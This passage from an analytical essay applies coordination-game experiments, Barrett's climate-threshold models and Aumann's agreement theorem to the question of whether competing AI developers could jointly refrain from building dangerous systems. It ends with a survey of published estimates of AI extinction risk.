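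The same arithmetic applies to AI companies. At a danger of 20%, a developer with one rival needs to be 44% sure of that rival's restraint. With four rivals who decide independently and would have equal chances in a race, it needs to be about 80% sure of each. At a danger of 12%, the required confidence rises from 81% with one rival to about 95% with four. A handful of companies is closer to a pair than to fourteen strangers, and assuming independence is too pessimistic if a public event can move all of them at once. But each additional company that catches up makes joint restraint harder, even if it is no more reckless than the rest.

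### What messages change

Van Huyck and colleagues' players could not talk, but in the early 1990s the economist Russell Cooper and three colleagues let students send messages in a two-person stag hunt. Each player earned 1,000 points if both cooperated, nothing for cooperating alone, and 800 for the safe choice whatever the other did. Cooperating was therefore worthwhile only for a player at least 80% sure that the other would cooperate, which is almost exactly the assurance a developer needs at a danger of 12%. In the later rounds, hardly any pairs cooperated without messages. About half did if one player could announce an intention, and about nine in ten did if both could.

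This is encouraging because Aumann had argued that such promises might be worthless, but his argument applies only weakly to this game. A student who played safe got 800 whatever the other player did and so, unlike a developer, gained nothing by misleading them.

Another experiment gave people a reason to lie. Three players each received a private hint about how much a public good was worth and then sent each other messages before contributing. Each player could gain by exaggerating the good's value, because the others would then contribute more. The messages were still largely truthful, and they influenced what people gave. When the experimenters increased the incentive to exaggerate, the players became less truthful and gained less from talking. An AI developer would gain more from misleading a rival than any experimenter could offer, which is a reason for caution about Cooper's nine-in-ten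 result.

Devetag and colleagues compared several ways of giving people the same advice. Their participants played the numbers game in pairs for thirteen rounds, with a new partner each round. After a few practice rounds, some participants' screens showed a suggestion to pick 7, but they didn't know whether anyone else had seen it. Others saw the suggestion, forwarded it to that round's partner and received a notice that the partner had read it. The experimenter read the suggestion aloud to another group. A control group got no advice.

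All the advice helped, including private advice. Devetag and colleagues expected the public reading to work best, but pairs coordinated more often when they had sent each other the message. This is surprising if the depth of shared knowledge is what matters, because the reading created common knowledge while the messages created only a couple of levels of shared knowledge. Perhaps participants took a forwarded suggestion as a sign that their partner meant to follow it. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the experimenter read the advice aloud once, while participants exchanged messages in every round.

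The result suggests that a public report on the danger may do less to coordinate developers than direct, repeated exchanges about what each plans to do. It also fits the earlier distinction between knowing the danger and knowing a rival's conduct.

### Loudspeakers outside the laboratory

In 2013 the political scientist Eric Arias tested the same idea in San Bartolomé Quialana, a community of about 2,500 people in the Mexican state of Oaxaca (Arias 2018, *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?*). Local partners produced a 57-minute audio soap opera against domestic violence, set in the village, and broadcast it over the town hall loudspeaker. Steep slopes kept the sound from reaching some households. Arias also invited randomly chosen households within range to listen together in the cafeteria next door to the town hall. Visitors gave the programme on CD to randomly chosen households out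 of range, to hear privately, and implied it was an exclusive preview. Interviewers then surveyed 340 people in 200 households.

The CD had no detectable effect, although every household that received one listened to it. Compared with the people who got CDs, those invited to the cafeteria were:

- considerably more likely to think that the community saw violence against women as a serious problem (by about two thirds of a standard deviation)
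- 20 percentage points more likely to say they would intervene or call the police if a neighbour were beating his wife
- 20 points more likely to sign a petition for a support group

Only about one in four of the invited households went to the cafeteria, and some others listened from home or just outside, so knowing that the programme was a public event may have mattered more than sitting in the room. Uninvited people who lived within earshot also came to think that their neighbours disapproved of violence more, but they were hardly more likely to sign the petition than people who had heard nothing.

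Arias's study comes closest here to directly testing whether publicity has an effect beyond that of information alone. One weakness, which Arias acknowledges, is that terrain rather than random assignment determined who could hear the loudspeaker, though the two areas looked similar on the characteristics Arias could check. The survey also took place within days of the broadcast and relied mostly on what people said they would do. In addition, a household that turns against violence gives up no advantage over its neighbours.

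People invited to the cafeteria became *more* pessimistic about whether the next generation of men would be less violent. Arias suggests that the broadcast may have taught them both that the community condemned violence and that violence was common. Public warnings about AI similarly convey both that the race is dangerous and that everyone is in it. Von Wendt himself fears that people who think the technology is inevitable will build it, and a warning could strengthen their belief that it is inevitable.

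*Local Media and the Shaping of Social Norms* (Gonzalez-Torres, 2022) found effects where far more was at stake, in the Ebola epidemic in Guinea. Using differences in which radio stations people could receive, Gonzalez-Torres estimates that 13% of cases would have been prevented if places that relied on a neighbouring community's station had their own. The paper argues that local broadcasts change a community's norms by becoming common knowledge within it, but local stations may also be more trusted and more relevant. Safer behaviour during an epidemic also protects the person who adopts it even if the neighbours don't change theirs, whereas a developer that stops alone gets no such protection.

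### When others' efforts make yours less necessary

In the experiments described so far, expecting others to cooperate made people more willing to cooperate themselves, but in Hong Kong, expecting others to protest made people less willing to join. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues studied 1,234 university students before the annual pro-democracy march of 1 July 2016 (*Protests as Strategic Games*, 2019). A week before the march, the researchers asked the students whether they planned to go and had them guess how many others in the study did, with a small payment for accurate guesses. The day before the march, they told a randomly chosen two thirds of the students the true figure, 17%. Two weeks after the march, they asked who had gone.

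Students who had guessed too low expected a higher turnout once they learned the true figure, and they became less likely to march than similar students who were not told it. Those who had guessed too high expected a lower turnout and became more likely to march. Cantoni and colleagues give three possible reasons. A march may need only a certain number of people to succeed, so others can make up the number. Students also thought a bigger march was more likely to provoke a crackdown. Finally, going to a small march shows more about a person's convictions than going to a large one.

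Each student received the figure individually, so the experiment did not compare public with private information. It tested a later step in von Wendt's argument, that people who expect others to act well will do the same. In this experiment, students who expected others to act left it to them. Cantoni and colleagues don't think this holds for all protests. They suspect it is most likely in long-running movements under partly free governments, and that people may behave differently in a single decisive confrontation with a dictator. Only 3% of the students marched, so the effects concern a small minority whose decision could be swayed.

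Whether developers would behave like the students depends on what they are contributing to. If any one company can cause the catastrophe, every company's restraint is needed, and none gains by leaving it to the others. But much of what people ask of AI companies helps even if only some of them do it. When several companies spend more on safety research that everyone can use, or slow down enough to give governments time to act, the danger also falls for those that contributed nothing. A company that learns its rivals are being careful could then decide that it can be a little less careful itself.

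### How close the games come to the real choice

At a danger of 20%, the developers' game most closely resembles both the six-person version in which everyone must contribute and the weakest-link game. In both, people prefer to cooperate if all the others do, and one holdout is enough to ruin the result. At a danger of 5%, it most closely resembles the version with two contributors, in which keeping the money always earns more. The butcher and baker scenario fits best when there are two companies and the danger is high.

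In all of these games, the worst a rival can do is reduce a player's profit. If the baker works alone, the butcher earns less, but both can always fall back on a safe income. Developers have no such option. A developer that builds because it fears its rival still faces the 20% chance of catastrophe, and so does the rival. The experiments may therefore exaggerate how attractive defection would be to someone who understands the danger. The next section covers games that add a shared loss, which are closer to the developers' situation.

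The small stakes matter less than they seem to in one respect, because multiplying every payoff by a billion doesn't change how much assurance a person needs, at least if they only want the best result on average. But kindness doesn't grow in proportion. Most of Deutchman's participants gave away thirty cents in the version where doing so could not earn them anything, but a person who does that may not give away the lead in the most valuable technology in the world. On the other hand, nobody in these studies was asked to risk their own life or their family's, and it is hard to guess which of these two differences would matter more.

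Students and online workers also decide alone, anonymously and in minutes, while executives have months, advisers, a history with each other, and boards and investors who may overrule them. Deutchman and colleagues excluded people who failed questions about the rules, roughly a fifth of those they recruited in the first two experiments and more in the third. That is sensible in a study of how people use common knowledge, but it removes one of the obstacles von Wendt lists, that some developers may not understand their situation.

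Repetition is the hardest feature of these experiments to reproduce in AI development. The fixed pairs in Van Huyck and colleagues' experiment reached the best outcome by playing repeatedly with the same person, and each mistake cost them a few cents. AI companies can build trust in a similar way through small, reversible steps, such as delaying a release or pausing one training run to see whether a rival does the same. They cannot practise the decision whether to go ahead with a potentially catastrophic system, because if a rival goes ahead once and catastrophe follows, there is no next round in which to respond.

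## Uncertainty about where the danger begins

Unlike the players in the previous section's laboratory games, countries negotiating over the climate may all suffer a disaster if they fail together, and none of them can escape it alone. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett (2013) found that fear of such a disaster can hold countries to an agreement without penalties if everyone knows where the danger begins. If they don't know, the agreement usually collapses, even though they fear the disaster just as much.

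### A catastrophe at a known point

In Barrett's model, N countries each decide how much to cut their emissions. Cutting by q units costs a country cq²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. Each unit cut by any country is worth b to every country, because it slows gradual warming. If total cuts fall short of a threshold T, the climate tips and each country also loses X.

Without the threshold, this would be a prisoner's dilemma. Every country would cut only b/c units, though all of them would gain if everyone cut more. Now suppose that everyone knows T and that every other country is cutting its equal share, T/N. A country that slackens saves at most (c/2)(T/N − b/c)², but the total then falls short and it loses X. It therefore does its share if

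X ≥ (c/2)(T/N − b/c)².

Barrett gives an example with 20 countries, b = c = 1 and a threshold of 600, so that each country's share is 30. The countries are jointly better off avoiding the catastrophe if it would cost each of them at least 50. If it would cost each at least 421, avoiding it is also a Nash equilibrium. Doing almost nothing is another, because no country will pay to reach 600 by itself. A treaty only has to move the countries from the bad equilibrium to the good one, and in Barrett's words "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". (Barrett does assume that countries keep to treaties they have joined, though they are free to stay out or withdraw.)

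Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be does not change this result if countries care only about the average outcome. In the running example, a 20% chance of losing 9 counts the same as a certain loss of 1.8.

Uncertainty about the threshold matters much more. Suppose T could be anywhere in a range of width R, with every value equally likely. The countries can still remove all the danger by cutting enough for the top of the range, Tmax. But a country that then cuts one unit less no longer brings on the catastrophe for certain. It raises the probability by 1/R, which costs it X/R on average, so it does its full share only if

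X/R ≥ cTmax/N − b.

The table shows how large the loss to each country must be in Barrett's example.

| Threshold | For the countries jointly to want no risk | For each to do its share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 600 | 50 | 421 |
| Between 590 and 610 | 55 | 590 |
| Between 500 and 700 | 113 | 6,800 |

If the loss is 1,000, the countries can coordinate when the threshold is 600 or lies between 590 and 610. When it could be anywhere from 500 to 700, they would all like to see the danger removed, yet each cuts 1 unit instead of the 35 it would take. (For the two uncertain cases, Barrett's own table puts the loss needed for coordination at 8,703 and 11,560. Those figures do not seem to follow from the paper's formula for each country's best choice, which gives the lower ones here.)

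### One more step

The same thing can happen to two AI companies. Suppose each can take up to ten steps towards more capable systems and earns 1 for each step it takes. Once their combined steps reach a certain total, a catastrophe occurs and each company loses 9.

In the first case, both companies know that the eleventh step between them is the fatal one. If each stops at five, each earns 5. Neither has a reason to continue, because a sixth step would gain it 1 and lose it 9, and taking all five of its remaining steps would gain it only 5 for the same loss. Both could also end up taking all ten steps, which leaves each with 10 − 9 = 1. Neither would then hold back, because a company whose rival takes all ten earns nothing if it takes no steps.

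Now imagine that the fatal step could be any from the fifth to the seventeenth, with equal probability. The average is still the eleventh, but to be completely safe each company must stop at two. This is what a third step would mean for the company that takes it:

| | Fatal step known | Fatal step one of 13 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain to the company | 1 | 1 |
| Expected loss to the company | 9 | 0.69 |
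| Expected loss to both together | 18 | 1.38 |

(In the middle column, the extra step is the eleventh overall.) When the fatal step is uncertain, a company gains 0.31 by taking another step, although the two companies together lose 0.38. The same is true of the next step and the one after that. Each company therefore takes all ten steps whatever the other does, and each ends up with 1 when it could have had 2. Uncertainty has turned the game into a prisoner's dilemma, although neither company has become greedier or less afraid of the catastrophe.

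Knowing more precisely where the danger begins could make the company stop. If the fatal step were one of only five, a further step would carry an expected loss of 1.8, and the company would not take it. In general, the companies can stay at the safe level if the number of possible fatal steps is smaller than the loss from a fatal step divided by the gain from one step. That ratio is nine in this example.

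### Experiments with a shared loss

The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested a game with a known threshold in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). In each group, six students started with €40 each and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds, without talking. If the account reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. If not, each lost all of it with a probability that varied between groups. Five of ten groups reached the target when that probability was 90%, one of ten when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%.

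The failures at 10% were sensible, because a student who paid nothing could expect to keep €36, against €20 for one who paid a fair share. At 90%, a student in a group that paid nothing could expect to keep only €4, yet half the groups still failed. Barrett thinks this is almost certainly because they couldn't communicate, and describes a treaty that would have prevented it, in which all six students promise €20 each. If one withdraws, the other five cut their joint contribution to €84, so the sixth must either pay the missing €36 or face the 90% risk. Either way that student can expect to keep €4 instead of €20, so nobody withdraws.

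Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, let people communicate and varied what they knew. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten, and ten groups played each of four versions of the game. Each student could contribute up to ten poker chips worth €0.10 each and ten worth €1 each. Every chip contributed earned everyone in the group €0.05, but if the group contributed too few, each member lost about €15. Each student went home with €32.50 if the members contributed equally to a total of 150 chips, and €16 if nobody contributed.

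Before deciding, each student proposed a group total and pledged an individual amount, neither of which was binding. The figures below are group averages.

| Chips needed | Loss | Proposed | Pledged | Contributed | Groups that avoided the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | €15 | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10–20 | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €15 | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
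| 100–200 | €10–20 | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Groups did no worse when they didn't know the size of the loss, but not knowing the threshold was ruinous, even though these groups proposed and pledged more than the others. When the students knew the threshold, 98% gave at least as much as they had pledged, and each of the two failures happened because one person gave much less. When they didn't know it, at least three quarters gave less than they had pledged. This suggests that AI developers' promises, too, will be more reliable if everyone knows which step would be disastrous, because each developer then has a strong reason to keep its word.

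### How narrow the uncertainty has to be

In theory, cooperation should break down sharply once the threshold's possible range is wider than about 16 chips. A student who withholds one expensive chip saves €1 and gives up €0.05, for a net gain of €0.95. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of ten chips, withholding one adds a 10% chance of losing €15, which costs €1.50 on average. In a range of twenty chips, it costs only €0.75. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with 500 students, again in groups of ten.

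| Chips needed | Expected loss from withholding one | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who gave at least their pledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 version had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss, whereas every group in the next two versions was certain to suffer it. The break came where the theory put it. (The results in the top and bottom rows match those from 2012 exactly, so they probably come from the same groups and are not a replication.)

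Later studies, in which people play many rounds and can watch each other, find a milder effect. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, used a version of Milinski's game with 240 people in groups of six, each with $40. When the groups knew they needed $120, 90% raised it. When the target could be anything from $0 to $240, 30% did. In two other versions, a surprise announcement halfway through narrowed the range. Narrowing it to $84–156 hardly helped, with 40% of groups reaching $120. Narrowing it to $108–132 raised the figure to 70%, although with only ten groups in each version this could have been chance.

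The same researchers then recruited 750 people online, in groups of five, for *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*. When the target was about half of what the groups owned, uncertainty about it did not reduce what people gave. All groups reached the target when they knew it, and 80% reached the expected target when they did not. When the target was about three quarters of what they owned, only 64% reached it even when they knew it, and 28% when they did not. So knowing exactly where the danger lies may not be enough if restraint requires a large enough sacrifice.

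Some groups in that experiment started with the easier target and learned halfway through that the real target was higher and more precisely known. They gave much more after that, but only 28% to 36% of them reached it, hardly better than groups that faced the higher, uncertain target from the start. A test showing that dangerous AI was closer than everyone had thought might likewise change companies' behaviour but come too late.

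*Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty* (Rocha, Schill and colleagues, 2020) appears to contradict this line of work, but the critical level in its field experiment was fixed. In the experiment, 256 Colombian fishers played a fishing game in groups of four and were paid for each fish caught. In some groups, a climate event might sharply slow the recovery of the stock whenever fewer than 28 fish were left. These fishers caught less than those who faced no such event, and cooperation did not break down even when they did not know how likely the event was. They were unsure whether crossing the critical level would matter, which is closer to the uncertainty about the loss that Barrett and Dannenberg also found harmless. The fishers could also talk freely and, unlike students in a computer room, shared a livelihood.

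Even a poorly known threshold seems better for cooperation than none. Hurlstone and colleagues cite another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which people cooperated more when the threshold for catastrophe was unknown than when there was no risk of catastrophe. Warnings about AI could therefore make companies somewhat more careful without making any of them careful enough.

### What the threshold would be for AI

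The running example assumes that everyone agrees which single system is dangerous, and that the chance of catastrophe jumps from zero to p when somebody builds it. This is Barrett's favourable case. Developers need to agree on which system it is, but they don't need to know whether it would really be catastrophic, because uncertainty about the outcome only changes the size of the expected loss. Even von Wendt says that nobody understands well what makes an AI uncontrollable, though people who speak of "not building superintelligence" often talk as if everyone would recognise the last safe system before it.

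The danger could instead rise smoothly as systems improve. Suppose each of twenty successive releases adds one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, until it reaches 20%. On a scale where winning is worth 1, each release adds 0.09 to a developer's expected harm. If each release also gained the developer a twentieth of the value of winning, or 0.05, no developer would want to make even the first one. Dividing a danger into small steps is therefore not enough to make developers want to take them.

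But a release can be worth far more than its share of the progress, because customers and investors follow whoever is ahead. If a release brings a lead worth 0.2, a developer gains by making it, and its rival then has the same reason to overtake. After twenty releases, neither developer has kept the lead, and both face a 20% danger that they would have refused to take on all at once. This is why von Wendt's near-uncontrollable but hugely profitable systems are such a problem for his argument.

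Barrett's reversal is not inevitable for AI, though. In the Magdeburg games, the loss was only about 16 times what a student saved by withholding a chip. If a catastrophe is thousands of times worse for a developer than missing the gain from one release, the developer will do better to stop even if the danger point is very uncertain. Barrett discusses the extreme case, drawing on work by the economist Martin Weitzman. If the worst outcomes are bad without limit, every country should put its economy on a war footing against climate change whatever the others do, and coordination becomes unnecessary. People who expect AI to cause human extinction may see the choice this way, but a company that counts only its own money will not, because it can lose no more than it is worth.

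Developers could also try to find the danger point by testing each new model for dangerous abilities. The experiments suggest that such tests would have to be very precise. Barrett warns that early signs of a climate threshold can fail to appear before a real one, or appear when there is none. For AI, nobody knows the range within which the danger point lies. Hurlstone and colleagues note that threshold uncertainty also harms cooperation when players do not know the odds.

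### Drawing a line anyway

An agreed capability line is a limit that developers choose together without knowing where the danger begins. The plan by Scher and colleagues sets a similar limit of 16 high-end chips outside monitored facilities, though nobody believes the danger begins at exactly the seventeenth chip. Developers could also set limits on the computing power used to train a model or on its scores in certain tests.

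Crossing such a line does not bring on a catastrophe, so developers need another reason to respect it. Barrett jokes that a Doomsday Machine set to go off at a chosen level of greenhouse gases would "solve" the problem of collective action. A milder substitute is the reaction of the other developers. Suppose the two companies that face thirteen possible fatal steps agree to stop at two steps each, and that each will match any further step the other takes. If A takes a third step and B does not respond, A can expect 2.31 instead of 2. If B matches it, A can expect only 1.62. Matching is in B's own interest, since B gains 0.31 by taking the extra step.

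The line makes this possible because both companies know which step counts as a breach. Without it, B could not distinguish A's third step from ordinary progress, and A could always say that it was being careful. The third step need not be more dangerous than the second, as long as both companies would treat it as the end of the agreement and B would notice it. If A could take all eight of its remaining steps while B stood still, A could expect about 4.5. An agreed line therefore depends on verification, even if nobody imposes a penalty.

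Putting the line in the wrong place can do serious harm. In this example, a line of five steps each would match the best single estimate of the danger point, but it would carry a 46% chance of catastrophe and leave each company with an expected value of 0.85, slightly less than if they had raced without any agreement. A line low enough to be safe gives up progress that may well have been harmless, and the companies will feel that loss every year. Companies may also come to see everything below the line as safe and feel free to rush up to it.

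An arbitrary limit is also easy to renegotiate. A company about to reach it can truthfully say that a slightly higher limit would be no more dangerous, and the next company can say the same about the new one. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that climate negotiators wanted scientists to set the threshold because one set by politicians would not be credible. In the 2009 Copenhagen Accord, countries named 2°C of warming as the scientific limit, but Hurlstone and colleagues point out that there is no scientific view that danger begins there. A year later, negotiators were already discussing 1.5°C, and the cuts countries had pledged were too small to meet even the 2°C target.

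The 2°C limit on global warming is a discouraging precedent but not a close one. It applies to the world as a whole, so no single country can be caught crossing it, whereas a capability limit would apply to each company's own systems. The harder problem for AI is deciding what to measure. Computing power is fairly easy to check, but better training methods can make a system more dangerous without using more computing power.

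Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that countries should rely less on fear of a threshold and more on treaties that change the incentives. One of their examples, the Montreal Protocol, protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries that stay out, which is enforcement in the sense used here. Their other example, the MARPOL treaty on pollution from ships, is more encouraging for von Wendt. It sets technical standards for oil tankers, and a country gains more from adopting such a standard when more of the others have adopted it.

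The least arbitrary place to stop may be at the systems that already exist. *Threatening thresholds* (Diekert 2017) models several users of a freshwater reservoir that seawater will ruin if they draw too much. They don't know how much is too much, but they know that their present use has done no harm. If that use is valuable enough, nobody gains by drawing more while the others hold steady. The same can be true of the two companies. If a catastrophe would also destroy existing businesses worth 5 to each, each company's loss rises from 9 to 14. A third step would then bring a company an average loss of 1.08 for a gain of 1, so both can stay where they are without either threatening to match the other's next step.

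Diekert's result depends on knowing that the present level is safe. This is reasonable for a reservoir, which will stay fresh at a rate of use that has kept it fresh before. But an AI system that has done no great harm so far may still do some later, when people give it new tools or run many more copies of it. A freeze at today's level would also preserve the lead of whichever company is ahead, and its rivals have little reason to see that level as the obvious place to stop.

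## Disagreement about how large the danger is

Imperfect tests could easily lead two companies to estimates of the risk that differ by a few percentage points, but published estimates by people who work on AI range from below 0.01% to 99.9%. Sharing what they know should narrow this range if these people simply have different information, but it may not if they started from different assumptions. In that case common knowledge can do harm, because each side can rely on the other to act on a view that the first side doesn't share.

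### One developer at 20%, the other at 5%

Suppose A puts the danger at 20% and B puts it at 5%. Each has heard the other's reasons and neither will budge. Here are the running example's payoffs, with each developer's worked out from its own estimate:

| | B refrains | B builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −2.6, 0.5 |
| **A builds** | −1, −1.4 | −1.8, −0.45 |

B does better by building, whatever A does. A would refrain if B did, but it knows that B will build. A then gets −1.8 by building and −2.6 by refraining, so both build.

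Both developers would still prefer that neither built. The race is worth −0.45 even by B's own estimate, so B would sign an agreement that bound them both. Without a penalty, B would then break the agreement, because building alone is worth 0.5. Any penalty above 0.5 would deter B, but B would still break the agreement if it only learned how worried A is.

Suppose B keeps its estimate secret, and A thinks it 70% likely that B also puts the danger at 20% and will refrain. A needs to be only 44% confident that B will refrain, so A refrains and B builds alone. If B publishes its estimate, A builds too, and a race is certain. In this one-off choice, secrecy leads only one developer to refrain, but that still helps if racing developers cut corners.

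When developers make more than one decision, keeping risk estimates secret can lead both to hold back. Suppose that in the first year each developer can take a visible preparatory step worth 0.2, such as starting work on an enormous data centre, and in the second year each decides whether to build. If B takes the step, A concludes that B isn't worried and races in the second year, which leaves B with 0.2 − 0.45 = −0.25. If B holds back, A still thinks B is probably worried and refrains in the second year, so B can build alone and get 0.5. B therefore holds back in the first year, as a worried developer would. A also holds back, for fear of starting a race with a rival who may share its worries. New evidence or a treaty could arrive during that year. If B had published its estimate at the start, A would have planned to race anyway, and both would have taken the step at once.

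If developers disagree about the danger, common knowledge of that disagreement can therefore prevent them from coordinating when they otherwise could have. Von Wendt wants AI company leaders to know what the others believe, but this could make coordination harder if some of them believe the danger is small.

### When sharing evidence brings people together

*Agreeing to Disagree*, the 1976 paper in which Aumann defined common knowledge, also proves that if two people have the same priors, and their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal. A person's prior is the probability they give the event before they receive any private information.

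Aumann illustrates this with a coin that may be biased, where two people start by thinking every degree of bias equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. One gets heads and thinks the next toss has a two-thirds chance of heads. The other gets tails and puts it at one third. When they tell each other their estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to one half. If each had tossed it several times without knowing how often the other had, one exchange might not be enough, but they would eventually agree if they kept exchanging revised estimates.

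A and B might disagree for this reason. If both started at about 10%, and A then saw an alarming test result while B saw an equally strong reassuring one, A could end up at 20% and B at 5%. Pooling the results would take both back to about 10%. (This would not help much, because at that level neither would hold back without being almost certain of the other.)

The proof is short. Suppose it were common knowledge that A's estimate is 20% and B's is 5%.

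1. Take every situation that a chain of doubts can reach from the actual one, as in the puzzle about the messy diners.
2. Since A's estimate is common knowledge, A would hold it in every one of these situations, whatever private evidence A had in each.
3. A's evidence divides the situations into groups, and the chance of catastrophe is 20% within each group. It must then be 20% across all of them together.
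4. The same reasoning about B gives 5% across the same situations.
5. Both figures are the chance of one event across one set of situations, worked out from the same priors, so they cannot differ.

Two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree. In Aumann's counterexample, four situations are equally likely, and the event happens in situations 1 and 4. Person A learns only whether the situation is among the first two or the last two. Person B learns only whether it is situation 4. In situation 1, A estimates one half and B estimates one third, and each knows the other's estimate. But B can't rule out situation 3, in which A would not know B's estimate. If they keep announcing their estimates in turn, B can rule out situation 3, and both end at one half.

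### Whether people start from the same place

The theorem's weak point is the assumption of common priors. John Harsanyi defended this assumption by arguing that people who had always received exactly the same information would have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. The economist Robin Hanson goes further and argues for the claim in the title of his essay, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*.

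Stephen Morris, in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995), asked why economists let people have their own preferences but not their own probabilities, when the standard theory of rational choice derives both from the same kind of evidence. Ziv Hellman's *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* adds that there was never a first moment when everyone had the same information. From birth, people have different experiences and interpret them through different models of the world.

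Aumann had doubts too, because people who respect each other's opinions often disagree strongly about probabilities. He thought this might be evidence against common priors. The disagreement might also mean that each person suspects the other of systematic errors in reasoning.

In practice, two executives could talk for a long time without finding out which kind of disagreement they have. Lipman's *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* (2003) showed that if people agree on what is possible, their beliefs about each other's beliefs, to any finite depth, could also have come from common priors. Betting is a better test in theory. According to Hellman, several economists independently proved that people lack a common prior exactly when some bet looks attractive to all of them. Nobody could collect on a bet about extinction, but A and B could bet on earlier warning signs.

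Different starting assumptions probably explain most of the wide disagreement about how dangerous AI is. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so there are no past cases to count, and the people who disagree have mostly read the same arguments. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complains that the probability of extinction the industry likes to cite has no data behind it. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that researchers lack even a clear framework for thinking about what is likely to happen if AI systems design their own successors. If both are right, A and B have little evidence to pool.

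### "The other side is probably less worried than I am"

Differing priors can also ruin coordination between developers whose estimates are almost identical. Izmalkov and Yildiz (2010), in *Investor Sentiments*, drop common priors from Carlsson and van Damme's investment game, in which investing in a project is worth θ, or θ − 1 if the other player stays out. Let s be the probability that a player gives to the other having a higher private estimate of θ. With common priors and symmetrical errors, s is one half. Without them it can be anything, and a player invests only if

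θ + s > 1.

So whether a player invests depends as much on their opinion of the other player as on the project's value. If that value is 0.4, both invest when s is 0.7 and neither does when s is 0.5. This holds however small the errors become. Neither player has to think the other's information is biased on average. A player might think, for example, that the other usually sees a slightly lower value and occasionally a much higher one.

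For AI developers, s is the chance that the rival is the more worried one. In the running example, doubts that spread from low estimates rule out joint restraint when the danger is below 1/(1 + 9s), which gives the earlier 18% when s is one half. The figure rises to 31% if each developer puts s at 25%, and falls to 13% if each puts it at 75%. Two executives who both estimate the danger at about 20% could therefore end up racing because each assumes the other is a little less worried. They can't both be right, and in this case publishing their estimates would help.

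In the laboratory, people seem to err towards cooperation. Participants in Heinemann and colleagues' experiments took the cooperative risk more often than theory predicted. Izmalkov and Yildiz think their model explains this, since people who expect others to be optimistic would take that risk more often. Szkup and Trevino (2020), in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, found that as private information became very precise, participants moved towards the outcome that was best for everyone rather than the risk-dominant one. They also suggest optimism about others as the explanation. AI executives who have spent years feuding may be less optimistic about each other than laboratory participants, who have no shared history.

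### How far apart the estimates are

The best-known survey asked 2,778 AI researchers several versions of the question in 2023. One version, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes, asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, so B in the example above is a typical researcher. The mean was much higher, because some researchers are far more worried than the rest. Roussel and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of the researchers, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale, so the threshold in the example divides the field fairly evenly.

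The table also includes two groups of forecasters from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit. "Superforecasters" are people who have done exceptionally well at predicting world events.

| Who answered | Outcome | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers, 2023 (1,321 answers) | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| Audience before a Harvard event on AI risk | Nearly the same wording | 40–60% | 50.5% |
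| AI experts in the tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | – |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | – |

The Harvard audience chose to spend an evening on the subject, which probably explains much of its pessimism.

Individuals differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It gives Musk's range as 10–30% and Amodei's as 10–25%. Amodei was talking about the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" (quoted by Scher and colleagues), which need not mean extinction.

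Some of the newest figures from insiders are higher. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites two other estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% for extinction without naming a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

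Williams's condition matters because a developer deciding whether to build needs to know the danger *if somebody builds*. Most surveys ask for the overall chance of disaster, which is lower if people might never build the system. Someone who answers 5%, but sees only an even chance that anyone builds superintelligence, puts the chance of disaster at 10% if it is built. The survey figures therefore probably understate p, and some of the apparent disagreement may be about whether anyone will build superintelligence.

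Governments seldom give numerical estimates of the risk. The closest substitute is a survey of 111 American national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reported in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). Most respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they personally find acceptable. Many of them were former officials, and the survey was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence.

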